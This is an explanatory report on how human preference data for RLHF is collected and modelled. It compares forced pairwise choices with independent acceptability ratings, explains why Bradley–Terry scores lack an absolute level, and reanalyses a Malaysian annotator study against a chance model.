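# Forced choices and independent ratings in human preference data: what each can show when several answers are acceptable

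## What are annotators asked, and what does each format let them say?

A large language model first learns by predicting what comes next in a huge body of text. That alone does not make it a good assistant, so developers then have people judge the model's answers and adjust the model towards the answers those people favour. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The people who judge the answers are called annotators (many papers call them labelers or raters). Most annotators see a prompt and some answers, and mark which answer is better. Developers could instead ask about each answer separately, and let the annotator approve of several answers or none. The difference between these formats matters most when a prompt has more than one good answer.

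*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of Malaysian annotators, uses the question "When did Malaysia become independent?" as its opening example. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, then joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. A model could reasonably answer "1957" (A), "1963" (B), or both dates with an explanation (C). Suppose an annotator finds A and B equally good, likes C somewhat better, and would be content with any of the three. The annotation format determines which of these judgments she can record.

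| Format | What she can record | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison, no tie | A over B | She finds them equally good |
| Pairwise comparison with a tie | A and B tie | Whether both are good or both are bad |
| Graded comparison | C slightly better than A | Whether A is good enough |
| Pick one from many | C | Any opinion on A and B, except that C beats them |
| Full ranking | C first, A and B level | Where the good answers stop |
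| Numerical rating, 1 to 7 | A 5, B 5, C 6 | Which number counts as good enough |
| Acceptability rating | A, B and C all acceptable | C is the best |

A pairwise comparison shows two answers to one prompt and asks which is better. It is a forced choice only if the annotator must pick one and cannot accept both or neither. A tie is a comparison in which the annotator marks neither answer as better, for whatever reason. Graded comparisons also record how much better the winner is, and small design decisions in the scale change the data. Lambert's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, compares two such scales. One has five points, with "tie" in the middle. The other, from the early work on Anthropic's Claude models, has eight points and no middle, so the annotator has to favor one answer.

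An independent rating is a judgment of one answer that doesn't limit how the annotator can judge the others. The rating may be a number. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) reports that annotators of text summaries usually use a scale from 1 to 5 and judge each summary without explicitly comparing it to the rest. An acceptability rating has just two values, acceptable and not acceptable. A person's acceptable set is all the answers she accepts for one prompt, and it may be empty. Her acceptance threshold is the quality an answer must reach before she accepts it. A rating of 5 out of 7 can meet one person's threshold but not another's, so numerical ratings do not reveal the acceptable set unless someone also asks where the threshold lies.

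### From judgments to a trained model

A model produces far too many answers in training for annotators to judge them all. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second network that learns from a limited set of human judgments to score any answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known account of this procedure. It describes the three steps OpenAI used to turn the language model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT.

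1. Contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 further prompts. The researchers split every ranking into pairs, so that four answers gave up to six comparisons and nine gave up to thirty-six. The reward model then learned to score the winner of each pair above the loser, with the gap between the scores standing for the odds that a person would prefer the winner (this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning comparisons into scores).
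3. The language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty held the model close to its starting point, to stop it from exploiting flaws in the reward model. This ran for 256,000 rounds of one prompt and one answer.

Much of the method's appeal comes from the finding that annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

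The Malaysian ranking, "C first, A and B level", becomes two wins for C, over A and over B, and a tie between A and B. Ouyang et al. encouraged ties during labeling but dropped them before training, so the training data omit the annotator's judgment that A and B are equally good and keep only the judgment that both are worse than C. The annotator would have been content with either A or B, but was never asked which answers were acceptable.

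Annotators compare only answers to the same prompt. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) points out that the reward model must nevertheless score any pair of prompt and answer, including prompts and answers that no annotator has seen. An answer about Malaysian history and a story about a frog therefore end up on the same numerical scale, even though nobody compared them.

### Why comparisons became the usual format

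The preference for comparisons predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human feedback to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and indicated which they preferred, typically within three to five seconds. The researchers chose this format mainly because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores.

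They also tested whether comparisons help the reward model learn. They trained it on the true score of each clip instead of human judgments, and compared this with training on comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the true scores varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. Neither method won consistently on the Atari games. This experiment is evidence about fitting a reward model, but it cannot support the claim about human consistency, since no human gave the scores.

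Researchers then applied the format to text, which exposed a difficulty that had been mostly hidden when annotators compared robots in motion. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) notes that its questions to annotators have no unambiguous correct answer, especially when the two texts are similar, and that similar pairs play a large part in its training. Even so, researchers came to regard comparison as the sounder measure. *SLiC-HF* (2023), a paper on training models to summarize, says it uses comparisons of summaries because they are "more reliable than pointwise rating".

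Saving annotators' effort was another reason. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), much of the work of a comparison was reading the source text, so the researchers asked for up to three comparisons among three summaries of the same passage. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank up to nine answers for a similar reason. This is a good argument for showing an annotator several answers to one prompt, but a weaker one for having them compare the answers, because someone who has read nine answers can also rate each one.

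Annotators often both compared answers and rated them individually. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had one set of instructions for comparing summaries and another for rating them on seven-point scales. The InstructGPT contractors rated every answer from 1 to 7 and gave it a series of yes-or-no labels, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or was inappropriate for a customer assistant, before they ranked the answers. The book-summary project also collected ratings from 1 to 7, explicitly to measure absolute rather than relative quality, but saved them for future experiments instead of using them in the main task. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on comparisons, reduced to a chosen and a rejected answer, and stores the ratings separately. So comparisons dominate largely because developers use them to train the reward model, and less because of any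 limit on what annotators could tell them.

### Several answers, or several ratings of one answer

"More than one option is reasonable" can mean that several answers to one prompt are acceptable, as with A, B and C above, or that several ratings of a single answer are reasonable. For example, an annotator might see only answer A, the bare "1957", and be asked whether it is misleading. She may think "yes" is right if the person who wrote the prompt meant the present federation, and "no" if they meant the end of British rule in Malaya.

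Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, which is about AI judges, language models that rate the output of other models in place of people. They distinguish between asking raters to select a single label and asking them to select every label they find reasonable. The labels a rater selects when asked for every reasonable one are her response set, which for the question about "1957" would contain both "yes" and "no". A rater who must choose either "yes" or "no" cannot report this response set. Guerdan and colleagues describe a fix, which is to add a "maybe" and instruct raters always to use it when both other labels seem reasonable to them. Without that instruction, one rater could use "maybe" to mean "both" and another could use it to mean "I don't know".

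With acceptability ratings, an annotator can accept as many answers as she likes, but she must still label each one "acceptable" or "not acceptable". If her verdict on "1957" depends on what the question meant, she has to choose an interpretation herself, and the data will not show that she did.

### Accepting several, accepting none, and "I cannot tell"

A format may let the annotator accept more than one answer, accept none, or say that she cannot tell. A task can offer any of these options without the others, and real tasks combine them in ways that are easy to overlook.

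*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds an "outside option" to the list of answers, which an annotator can pick to reject them all. She still cannot accept two answers, because she can pick only one item from the list. In the 2017 robot and Atari study, by contrast, contractors could mark two clips as equally good or say that they were unable to compare them. Christiano and colleagues counted an "equally good" reply as half a vote for each clip in the training data and excluded "unable to compare" replies. Contractors could not report that both clips were poor.

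The wording of an extra option can also merge very different opinions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave moral dilemmas to language models, not people, and offered two replies besides the two actions. The instructions defined "Equal" as "equally valid/invalid", so approving of both actions and rejecting both produced the same record. They defined "Depends" as "it depends / cannot decide". If the question were about Malaysia's date of independence, that reply could come from someone who knows enough history to think the date depends on which country is meant, or from someone who cannot decide because they know nothing about Malaysia.

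Ties in the InstructGPT project were similarly ambiguous. Contractors used them for answers of similar quality. Under the instructions for the final evaluations, they were also to mark a tie when two answers were about equally helpful, both were untruthful or harmful in different ways, and they could not work out which would do more harm.

Acceptability ratings do better on two of these points but not the third. Participants in the Malaysian study could accept any number of the three answers, including zero, and could skip a prompt if it made them uncomfortable. But the instructions gave only two marks for each answer, and neither meant "I don't know". An annotator who has never heard of the 1963 federation has to guess whether "1963" is acceptable, as she would in a forced choice between "1957" and "1963". In both formats, the data don't show whether she was guessing or giving an opinion.

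### A clash of terms

Survey researchers use "forced choice" to mean almost the opposite of what it means in AI research. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the preferences of language models, a forced choice presents two outcomes and requires the respondent to select one. In a survey, a forced-choice question requires a yes or no for every item on a list, whereas a "check all that apply" question lets people tick some boxes and leave the others blank. Smyth and colleagues (2006), in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, and the Pew Research Center (2019) use the term in this sense. Because respondents may say yes to every item, the survey format is an independent rating in the terms used here.

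In Pew's surveys, "forced choice" means asking about each option separately, not making people choose between options as in AI feedback. Pew reports that, in repeated studies, more people endorsed each option under this format. Anyone who overlooks the difference in terminology will get the result backwards and conclude that making people choose between options raises approval.

The term "Likert scale" is also ambiguous, though less so. Papers on summarization mostly use it for an independent rating of one text, while Lambert uses it for graded comparisons of two.

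### Separate ratings, shared reading

Annotators who give each answer an "independent" rating may still compare the answers. Chua and colleagues showed participants the prompt and all three answers, then asked for a separate verdict on each. The InstructGPT contractors rated the answers to a prompt one at a time, in succession, and then ranked them. By the third answer, an annotator has just read two others. She may find the bare "1957" acceptable when she sees it alone, but thin after reading an answer that explains both dates.

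Survey research gives some reason to take this seriously. MeasuringU, a user experience research firm, compiled comparisons between check-all lists and separate yes-or-no items. The two formats differed by at most 1.6% when the yes-or-no items appeared together in a grid, and by 3.1% to 24% when respondents saw them one at a time. These figures are only a hint, because they come from different surveys on different subjects, and checking items in a list is much easier than judging paragraphs of text. A study that wanted ratings free of comparison would have to show each annotator only one answer per prompt, so a different annotator would have to read the prompt for each rating.

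## What can a choice between answers not reveal, however much data there is?

An annotator who picks "1957" over "1963" as the date of Malaysia's independence may find both answers acceptable, or neither. If 62 of 100 annotators pick "1957", a developer could hire 10,000 more and learn that share to within about a percentage point, but would still know only how the two answers compare, not whether annotators find either one acceptable. This limit comes from the formula that turns comparisons into scores.

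### The Bradley–Terry formula

The Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, link its original purpose to ranking sports teams. In the model, each team has a hidden strength above zero, and its chance of beating an opponent is its share of their combined strength. A team with strength 3 therefore has a three in four chance of beating a team with strength 1.

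Reward models use the logarithm of this strength as the score, because a logarithm can take any value, positive or negative. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives both versions. If answers A and B have scores a and b, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = sigmoid(a − b)

Here exp(a) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. It gives 50% when z is 0 and approaches 100% as z grows.

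For each comparison, training penalizes the reward model by −log sigmoid(winner's score − loser's score), which depends only on the gap between the two scores. The penalty is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.47 when the winner is ahead by 0.5, and 0.97 when the winner is behind by 0.5.

Adding a constant k to both scores leaves the fraction unchanged. Since exp(a + k) equals exp(a) × exp(k), every term is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels. The sigmoid version shows this more directly, because (a + k) − (b + k) is just a − b. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves a slightly stronger result, in which the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A developer could raise all the scores for the Malaysian question by 10 and lower all the scores for a story about a frog by 3, and the model would fit the annotators' comparisons exactly as well as before.

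For example, suppose the answers "1957" and "1963" have scores of 2 and 1.5. Suppose also that a second prompt asks when Singapore left Malaysia, which happened in 1965, and that its two candidate answers, "1967" and "1975", have scores of −1.5 and −2. The gap is 0.5 in both cases, so the higher-scoring answer is chosen sigmoid(0.5), or about 62%, of the time. "1957" is therefore chosen over "1963" as often as "1967" is chosen over "1975", although both answers to the first prompt are defensible and both answers to the second are wrong.

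Statisticians call a quantity unidentified if even unlimited data could not determine it. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, apply the term to Bradley–Terry scores because adding the same constant to every score would fit the data equally well. Sun and colleagues describe a public leaderboard where people had compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, with over 26,000 matches per chatbot on average. That is plenty of data for estimating the gaps between chatbots, but it cannot show whether even the top chatbot is good enough for a given job.

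Comparisons across prompts would remove part of the uncertainty. Sun and colleagues argue that their theory gives no reason to compare only answers to the same prompt. If annotators also compared the answer "1957" with the frog story, a developer could no longer shift the scores for one prompt without shifting those for the other. With enough such links, the whole data set would have one unknown constant instead of one per prompt. A developer still could not tell a data set of good answers from a data set of bad ones using the comparisons alone. It is also unclear what an annotator would mean by calling a date better than a story.

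Researchers usually set the unknown constant by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) mentions earlier projects that set the average to zero for every prompt. Under that convention, the scores 2 and 1.5 become 0.25 and −0.25, and so do −1.5 and −2. None of these conventions makes zero the dividing line between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

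### Adding an acceptance threshold

A model of acceptability needs one more number, the acceptance threshold t:

P(accept A) = sigmoid(a − t)

An answer whose score equals the threshold has a 50% chance of acceptance. With the threshold at 0, the example looks like this:

| Answer | Score | Chance of winning its comparison | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1957" | 2 | 62% | 88% |
| "1963" | 1.5 | 38% | 82% |
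| "1967" | −1.5 | 62% | 18% |
| "1975" | −2 | 38% | 12% |

More than four in five people would accept the answer "1963" and fewer than one in five would accept "1967", yet "1963" loses most of its comparisons and "1967" wins most of its own.

The acceptability formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with the threshold in place of the other answer's score. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* derives it by treating "reject them all" as another option with its own score. Wang and colleagues arrive at the same formula by calling an answer good if it would beat a reference answer. They had to choose the threshold themselves because their comparisons did not determine it. When training for harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. A stock reply would not work for helpfulness, so they generated 64 answers per prompt and used them to estimate a score that 85% of answers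 would fall below. Had they chosen 95% instead, fewer answers would have counted as good, with the same answers and the same annotator choices.

Direct ratings, unlike comparisons, can supply a meaningful zero point. Wang and colleagues note that if annotators label each answer good or bad, a reward model can learn the log-odds that an answer is good, so a score of zero means an even chance. This score is a − t, where a is the answer's quality and t is the threshold for acceptance. Adding 10 to both the threshold and the quality of every answer would leave every chance of acceptance unchanged, so acceptability ratings can't reveal absolute quality any more than comparisons can.

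This matters when different prompts call for different standards. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* assumes that annotators will be stricter about a factual question than a creative one, and estimates only how far each answer is above or below the threshold for its prompt. Under that assumption, a factual answer and a poem that each have 80% acceptance need not be equally good, and an answer with 18% acceptance may be poor or may have been judged against a demanding standard. Thresholds also differ between people, which makes acceptance rates even harder to interpret.

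Another weakness of the model is that it uses the same score for choosing and for accepting. An annotator might choose the more detailed of two answers but reject it when rating it alone, because of a small error she would overlook in a comparison. The 88% in the table depends on this assumption as well as on the invented scores.

A threshold also changes how much an improvement counts. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats a good reference 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. Hardly anyone would care about the difference. Yet with a typical form of RLHF and a particular strength of penalty, training on the raw scores multiplies the ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's by about ten. If training instead rewards the log-probability that an answer is good, the ratio is multiplied by only 1.01.

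### When the missing level matters

For some purposes, a developer doesn't need to know the level of the scores. RLHF's last step multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies all these factors by the same amount, which the rescaling undoes. Rafailov and colleagues use this to prove that adding the constant doesn't change the best possible model. Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, since its purpose is to help find better ones. Comparisons are also enough for a system that must pick one of several answers to a prompt, even if all of them are bad.

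A system that is allowed to decline to answer or pass the question to a person has to assess whether its best candidate is good enough. How good each answer is also matters to a developer who wants to keep the best 30% of answers in a large data set, because that requires comparing answers to different prompts.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this second case. They trained small reward models on human ratings of helpfulness, from 0 to 4, for four answers to each of 5,239 prompts. One version learned each prompt's average rating and the differences between its answers, while another learned only the differences. Each version then scored answers to 1,123 new prompts, and the researchers looked at the human ratings of its top 30%.

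At the larger of two model sizes, the version without averages was slightly better at ordering answers to the same prompt, with 76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3% for the version with averages. But the answers it selected were rated 0.118 points lower on average, a small difference on a scale from 0 to 4, though it appeared in all five repetitions. A third version, trained on averages shuffled among the prompts, did about as badly, so the benefit came from the correct averages and not merely from an extra target. In a separate experiment on pairs of answers, a model with ordinary Bradley–Terry training selected answers rated 0.18 points lower than the version with averages did. That experiment tests the effect of the missing level less cleanly, because its ratings varied little from prompt to prompt.

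They also tested six existing reward models, three of which had learned from comparisons, by subtracting from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt. This removed the level but kept the order of the answers to each prompt. Surprisingly, the average rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, which should not have happened if the levels had been arbitrary. The biggest drop was for a model that had learned from comparisons.

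The levels in a comparison-trained reward model can be informative, even though the comparisons did not determine them. A plausible explanation is that the network uses the same features to score answers to every prompt. If it has learned that a garbled answer loses to a clear one, it may also give low scores to all the answers to a prompt when they are all garbled. Developers may benefit from this, but they cannot check it by collecting more comparisons between answers to the same prompt, because any other set of levels would predict those comparisons equally well.

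### Fifty people on each side

The examples so far treat a group of annotators as if they shared one set of scores. The ambiguity is worse when people disagree. Suppose that, of 100 people, 50 choose A and 50 choose B. At least three very different populations fit this result:

| What people think | Choose A | Choose B | Accept A | Accept B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone accepts both | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
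| Half accept only A, half accept only B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Everyone rejects both | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first and third populations, people who have no real preference might pick at random, or some slight difference in taste might divide them evenly. The Bradley–Terry model gives A and B equal scores in all three populations, but a developer would want to treat each one differently. Either answer will do for the first. For the second, the language model might give both answers or ask the user what they meant. The third needs a new answer.

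Asking the same people again would help a little, because those who chose at random would often switch, while those who accept only one answer would mostly stick with it. But it couldn't distinguish people who like both answers from people who dislike both, or people with a slight but stable preference from people who find the other answer unacceptable.

Acceptability ratings distinguish the three populations immediately, but they can also be ambiguous if the developer keeps only the totals. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 50 accept A and 50 accept B. These may be two rival camps, as in the second row of the table, or half the people may accept both answers while the other half accepts neither. Mixtures are also possible. For example, 20 people may accept both, 30 only A, 30 only B and 20 neither. Any number from 0 to 50 can accept both, and the same number then accept neither.

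These populations call for different responses. If a system could give each person whichever answer they accept, it would satisfy all 100 people in the rival camps. In the population where half the people accept neither answer, it would satisfy only 50, and the other 50 would need a new answer.

Wang and colleagues face the same mathematical problem when they combine properties of an answer. The probability that an answer is helpful and the probability that it is harmless do not determine the probability that it is both. They assume that the two judgments are statistically independent for a given answer. If the same assumption held for the 100 people, 25 would accept both answers, 25 only A, 25 only B and 25 neither. This is one more population that fits the totals, and it is unlikely if people's views on A and B have a common cause, such as which event they count as independence.

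To resolve the ambiguity, a developer has to record the whole set of answers each person finds acceptable. A study that shows each annotator only one answer per prompt can't provide these sets, however many annotators it has, because nobody judges both A and B.

### What acceptability ratings leave out

If everyone agreed with the annotator in the Malaysian example, who accepts all three answers but likes C best, C would win every comparison it was in, but all three answers would have 100% acceptance. The comparisons would show that people prefer C, which no number of acceptability ratings could reveal.

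If the acceptability model is right, different acceptance rates reveal an order. In the earlier example, acceptance rates of 88% and 82% correctly rank "1957" ahead of "1963". But acceptance rates and comparisons can rank answers differently. Suppose 60 of 100 people accept both A and B but prefer A, and the other 40 accept only B. A wins the comparison by 60 to 40, although everyone accepts B and only 60% accept A. Which answer is better depends on whether the aim is to give the majority the answer they prefer or to avoid giving anyone an answer they reject.

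Numerical ratings lose less, but they have a version of the same problem. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) imagine an annotator who rounds her precise sense of a text's quality up to a whole number from 1 to 5. Two texts that round to the same number then look equally good, even if she prefers one of them. Acceptability ratings are coarser than this five-point scale. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that averaging whole-number ratings can reverse the order of two systems. Suppose the first system always writes texts with a quality of 3.0, which she rates 3. Half the second system's texts have a quality of 2.1, which she also rates 3, and half have a quality of 3.1, which she rates 4. The first system has the higher average quality (3.0 against 2.6) but the lower average rating (3 against 3.5). This can happen only if the systems differ by less than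 one point, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky observe that researchers often compare systems that are about that close.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that a system may win more than half of its comparisons and still be the less desirable of the two if it sometimes fails catastrophically. Comparisons can hide this because a narrow win and a catastrophic loss each count as one comparison.

### Rankings and acceptable sets

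A full ranking records one person's preference on every pair, so it shows which preferences go together in the same person. Suppose half of a population ranks the answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, just as it would in a population where all six possible rankings were equally common. B is nobody's favorite in the first population and the favorite of a third of the people in the second, but someone who collected each pair from different annotators could not tell the two populations apart.

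Reward models may not use this extra information. Ouyang and colleagues processed all the pairs from one ranking together because the model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs into the rest of the data, but the training loss was still an average over separate pairs.

Even a complete ranking has no cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable answers. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If C has score c, the chance of the ranking C, A, B is

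exp(c) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + exp(c)) × exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Adding a constant to all three scores multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same factor, so the fractions don't change. Rafailov and colleagues state this result for Plackett–Luce models in general. An annotator's ranking of nine excellent answers would look the same as a ranking of nine useless ones.

Three answers allow 6 strict rankings (3 × 2 × 1) and 8 acceptable sets (2 × 2 × 2, since each answer is either in or out). Neither the ranking nor the acceptable set can be worked out from the other, even though there are more acceptable sets. If anyone who accepts an answer also accepts every answer she ranks above it, each ranking is compatible with 4 acceptable sets. For example, someone who ranks the answers C, A, B could accept none of them, only C, both C and A, or all three. Someone who accepts only A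 and C could rank either of them first. Knowing both the ranking and the acceptable set would therefore distinguish 24 cases (6 × 4).

As the number of answers grows, the possible rankings come to far outnumber the possible sets of acceptable answers. Nine answers, the most that the InstructGPT contractors ranked at once, allow 362,880 strict rankings but only 512 acceptable sets. Yet each ranking is compatible with ten of those sets, from the empty one to all nine answers.

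## What appears when people may accept several answers or none?

Chua and colleagues' Malaysian study recorded the full set of answers each participant found acceptable, so it can show how often people accept several answers, just one, or none. For each of the 107 prompts, three of the 20 participants in the final sample rated the same three answers. This produced 321 such sets from 963 separate ratings, of which 625 (65%) were "acceptable".

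To get prompts about things Malaysians really argue over, the researchers collected almost 700,000 pieces of text from the forum Lowyat.net, Reddit, Threads and YouTube podcasts, and used them to identify 150 topics in language, culture and local policy. They then created 20 personas, such as "Scammed Citizen" and "Passionate Patriot", and generated prompts in Malay and English to match. Three different language models wrote the answers. The researchers told one to agree with the position in the prompt, another to disagree, and the third to lay out the dilemma without taking a side.

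Participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of the 321 cases (two answers in 140 cases and all three in 85). They accepted one answer in 90 cases and none in 6.

Chua and colleagues also counted how many answers to each prompt had majority support, meaning that at least two of an answer's three raters accepted it. Two or more answers had majority support on 85 prompts (79%), one did on 21 prompts, and none did on the remaining prompt. The 79% is the study's headline result and the "hidden consensus" of its title.

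### What a single winner leaves out

In this study, Chua and colleagues criticize single-winner aggregation, which reduces people's judgments on a prompt to the answer with the most support. They call the resulting loss Preference-Validity Compression and define it as the collapse of several "plural-valid" answers, meaning answers that are valid under different interpretations of the prompt, into one training target. They prove that something is always lost when a prompt has more than one such answer, though the proof is short, since keeping only one answer means dropping the rest.

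In practice, the study counts an answer as valid if two out of three participants accept it. This standard is reasonable for questions of manners or policy but less so for questions of fact, because two out of three people can easily be wrong about a date.

In one of the study's examples, about a proverb on village life, all three raters accepted an answer that gave practical cultural advice. Two of them also accepted an answer that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than a personal insult. Single-winner aggregation would discard this second answer. For another prompt, about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted the practical advice, and two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against the demands of a career. In both cases, the second answer adds something the winner lacks, and one fewer rater accepted it.

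In the published totals, keeping only one winner per prompt would also drop more than half of the majority-supported answers. Answers A, B and C had majority support on 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively, for a total of 232. Keeping one per prompt would preserve 106 and drop 126. Even if all three raters had accepted every winner, the winners would account for only 321 of the 625 individual acceptances. Reward models usually learn from pairs, so how training handles several accepted answers is a separate question.

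### What chance alone would produce

Chua and colleagues see the multiple acceptances as a sign that participants approached the prompts through different cultural or practical frames. We can test how far the 79% supports this by assuming that there were no such frames and that every rating independently had the same 65% chance of being "acceptable". The calculation that follows is this report's, not Chua and colleagues'.

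Let p be the chance that one participant accepts one answer, which is 625/963, or 0.649. An answer has majority support if two or three of its three raters accept it, and the probability of that is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.717

The same formula then gives the probability that two or three of the three answers have majority support:

3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 0.805

Chance alone would therefore produce two or more majority-supported answers on about 80% of prompts, or 86 out of 107. The study found 85. For unanimous acceptance, replacing q with p³ (0.273) in the formula gives 18%, or about 20 prompts. The study found 23 (21.5%). Chance would typically shift either count by about four prompts, so both results are well within the range it would produce.

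The rest of the totals look much the same:

| | Observed | Expected by chance (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts where all three answers had majority support | 41 | 39 |
| Prompts where exactly two did | 44 | 47 |
| Prompts where exactly one did | 21 | 18 |
| Prompts where none did | 1 | 2 |
| Cases where a participant accepted three answers | 85 | 88 |
| Cases where a participant accepted two | 140 | 142 |
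| Cases where a participant accepted one | 90 | 77 |
| Cases where a participant accepted none | 6 | 14 |

The clearest departure from chance is in the last row, where participants rejected all three answers less than half as often as the model predicts. They may have been reluctant to reject everything, or three answers written from different perspectives may usually include one that a given person finds acceptable.

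The model used here is a standard one in research on approval voting, where voters can approve as many candidates as they like. It is called "p-impartial culture" in that field, and *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024) reports that 31% of papers on approval elections use it or a variant. In *How to Sample Approval Elections?* (2022), Szufa, Faliszewski and colleagues treat it as one end of a scale of agreement between voters. At the other end, all voters approve exactly the same candidates.

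The 79% reveals so little partly because chance alone would produce two majority-supported answers on 80% of prompts, and that share would rise only to 100% if all three raters accepted the same two answers every time. The share of prompts with two or more unanimously accepted answers is a more sensitive measure, because it would rise from 18% under chance to 100% under full agreement. In the study it was 21.5%, close to the chance level.

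The totals are consistent with mild agreement among raters about which answers were acceptable, but probably not with strong agreement. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026) describes a version of the model in which each option has its own chance of approval. Suppose half the answers had a 75% chance of acceptance and the other half 55%. Then 80% of prompts would have two or more majority-supported answers and 21% would have two or more unanimously accepted ones, which fits the study at least as well as a uniform 65% chance does. If half the answers had a 90% chance and the other half 40%, the figures would be 73% and 35%, and 35% is much too high to match the study.

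### Frames, leniency and guesswork

Participants may have had firm reasons for every rating, even though the chance model fits the results well. The researchers assigned prompts at random, so chance determined whose reasons counted for which prompt, and firm but differing reasons would look the same as random ticking in the totals. The 79% is therefore not evidence for cultural frames, because the same figure would appear without them, but the calculation doesn't refute the idea either.

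Some of the ratings may not reflect a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, point to sixty years of behavioral research in which people answered questions without a real opinion, made up preferences on the spot, or understood the same question differently. They argue that developers should establish whether annotators' answers measure a preference at all before deciding how to combine them. This applies to acceptability ratings as much as to comparisons.

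Chua and colleagues checked whether participants were accepting answers indiscriminately. For each participant, they calculated the average number of answers accepted per prompt and the share of those acceptances that went to majority-supported answers. If people who accepted more answers were being careless, a smaller share of their acceptances should have gone to majority-supported answers. The researchers found no such relationship (correlation = −0.09, p = 0.71).

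Random acceptance would give the same result. An answer that one participant has accepted needs only one of the other two raters to reach a majority. If those two accept answers at random 65% of the time, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.351², or 88%. That chance is the same whether the first participant accepts nearly everything or hardly anything. The participants' actual shares ranged from 71% to 100%, on either side of that figure. The check therefore cannot distinguish careful participants from careless ones, who could have scored equally well.

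The same data suggest that participants had different acceptance thresholds. The most selective participant accepted an average of 1.33 answers per prompt, and the most lenient accepted 2.69. If each participant judged about 16 prompts (321 divided by 20) and all had the same 65% chance of accepting an answer, nearly all the averages should fall between about 1.5 and 2.4. The workloads may have been uneven, which would widen that range, but some people were probably just easier to satisfy, which need not have anything to do with culture.

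Other features of the study could have raised the number of acceptances. The models didn't always take the positions the researchers assigned, and on sensitive prompts they sometimes took the same cautious position. Accepting two nearly identical answers is not a sign of plural values. Participants also read in the instructions that there was no single correct answer and that disagreement was expected, which may have made them more willing to accept answers.

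The introduction asked whether each answer was acceptable "to you", while the rating instructions asked whether it was acceptable as a reply "in the Malaysian context". A participant who dislikes an answer but knows that many other Malaysians would find it fine could reject it under the first wording and accept it under the second. If she accepts many answers under the second wording, that might reflect how well she knows her country rather than several views of her own.

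To find frames, a study would have to show that people who share a background or an outlook accept the same answers more often than people who don't. Chua and colleagues could not show this with 20 participants, some of whom were the only member of their age or ethnic group, and they used demographic information only as context. Their labels for the viewpoint of each answer don't help much either, because five researchers assigned them independently without settling their disagreements and ended up with 127 different labels, many of which occur on a single topic. The written justifications that participants gave for each rating are more promising, because a researcher could use them to check whether people who accepted the same answer did so for the same reason.

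### Did A or B have more support?

Chua and colleagues also claim that single-winner aggregation changes which answers appear to have the most support. A won most often, followed by B and then C, but B moved ahead of A when they counted every answer with majority support. This comparison is meaningful in principle because each letter refers to the same kind of answer across prompts. For example, A always came from the model that was supposed to agree.

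But the second ranking puts B ahead by 80 prompts to 79, so the result could have been a tie if one participant had judged one answer differently.

A bigger problem with the first ranking is that the number of wins depends heavily on how the researchers broke ties. On 44 of the 107 prompts, two or three answers tied for the most acceptances. The formula defines the winner as one of the answers with the highest acceptance rate, but does not specify which one wins a tie.

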